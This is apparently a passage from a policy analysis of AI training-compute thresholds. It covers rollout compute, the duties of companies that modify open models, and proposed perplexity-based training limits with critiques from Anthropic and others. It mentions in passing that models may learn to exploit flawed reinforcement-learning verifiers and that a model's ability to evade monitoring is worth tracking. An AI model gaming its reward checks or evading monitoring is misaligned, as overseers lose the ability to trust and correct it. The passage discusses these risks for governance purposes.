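Even if all operations count toward the threshold, a developer could commit more hardware to rollouts than to pretraining before reaching it, because each chip performs fewer operations when generating. A rollout chip in the main example runs at about 5 percent of its peak, which is within the 5 to 20 percent range that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning. Their appendix uses a range of 1 to 10 percent. About 9,600 H100s pretraining a model at 40 percent of peak reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. Reaching that total in the same time by generating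 rollouts would take about 76,000 H100s, eight times as many.

Whether rollouts count as training compute hardly matters for the leading laboratories, since pretraining alone puts their models over the threshold. It matters more to a company that starts from someone else's open model, as Cursor did. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit for modifying it is about 10²⁴. A run like the main example would exceed that limit after about 5,400 updates if rollouts count, and after about 12,600 if only the trainer's work counts. At 1,000 updates, a common length, it would be well below the limit in both cases.

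### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, under which developers would agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity and other measurements until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and a lower value is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's per-token figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word.

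In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal but noted that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

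Those comparisons overstate what training alone contributed, because o1 and o3 also write far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o does. They are still strong evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model without changing the quantity that the limit would apply to.

Kaplan therefore expects that limiting pretraining alone would push laboratories to put more into reinforcement learning, where the risk of a model acquiring unintended aims may be greater. Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories could use the wait to find better training methods. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A large pool of rollout workers would make such flaws more harmful, because a policy that practises more against a faulty verifier has more chances to learn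 to exploit it.

Such a limit would also make scattered chips more valuable, because it would restrict pretraining, which they are worst at, but not post-training, which they are best at. How far a developer could get with post-training alone depends on whether today's pretrained models are good enough to build on. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training could turn these models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build still more capable systems despite the cap, but they give no calculation to support this. The ScaleRL runs give some reason for doubt, because the starting model affected the performance ceiling more than anything else in the study.

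Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal from the start. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step to which developers could add other limits. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. All three measures would reflect progress made with rollouts, whether the chips were in one building or spread across many.
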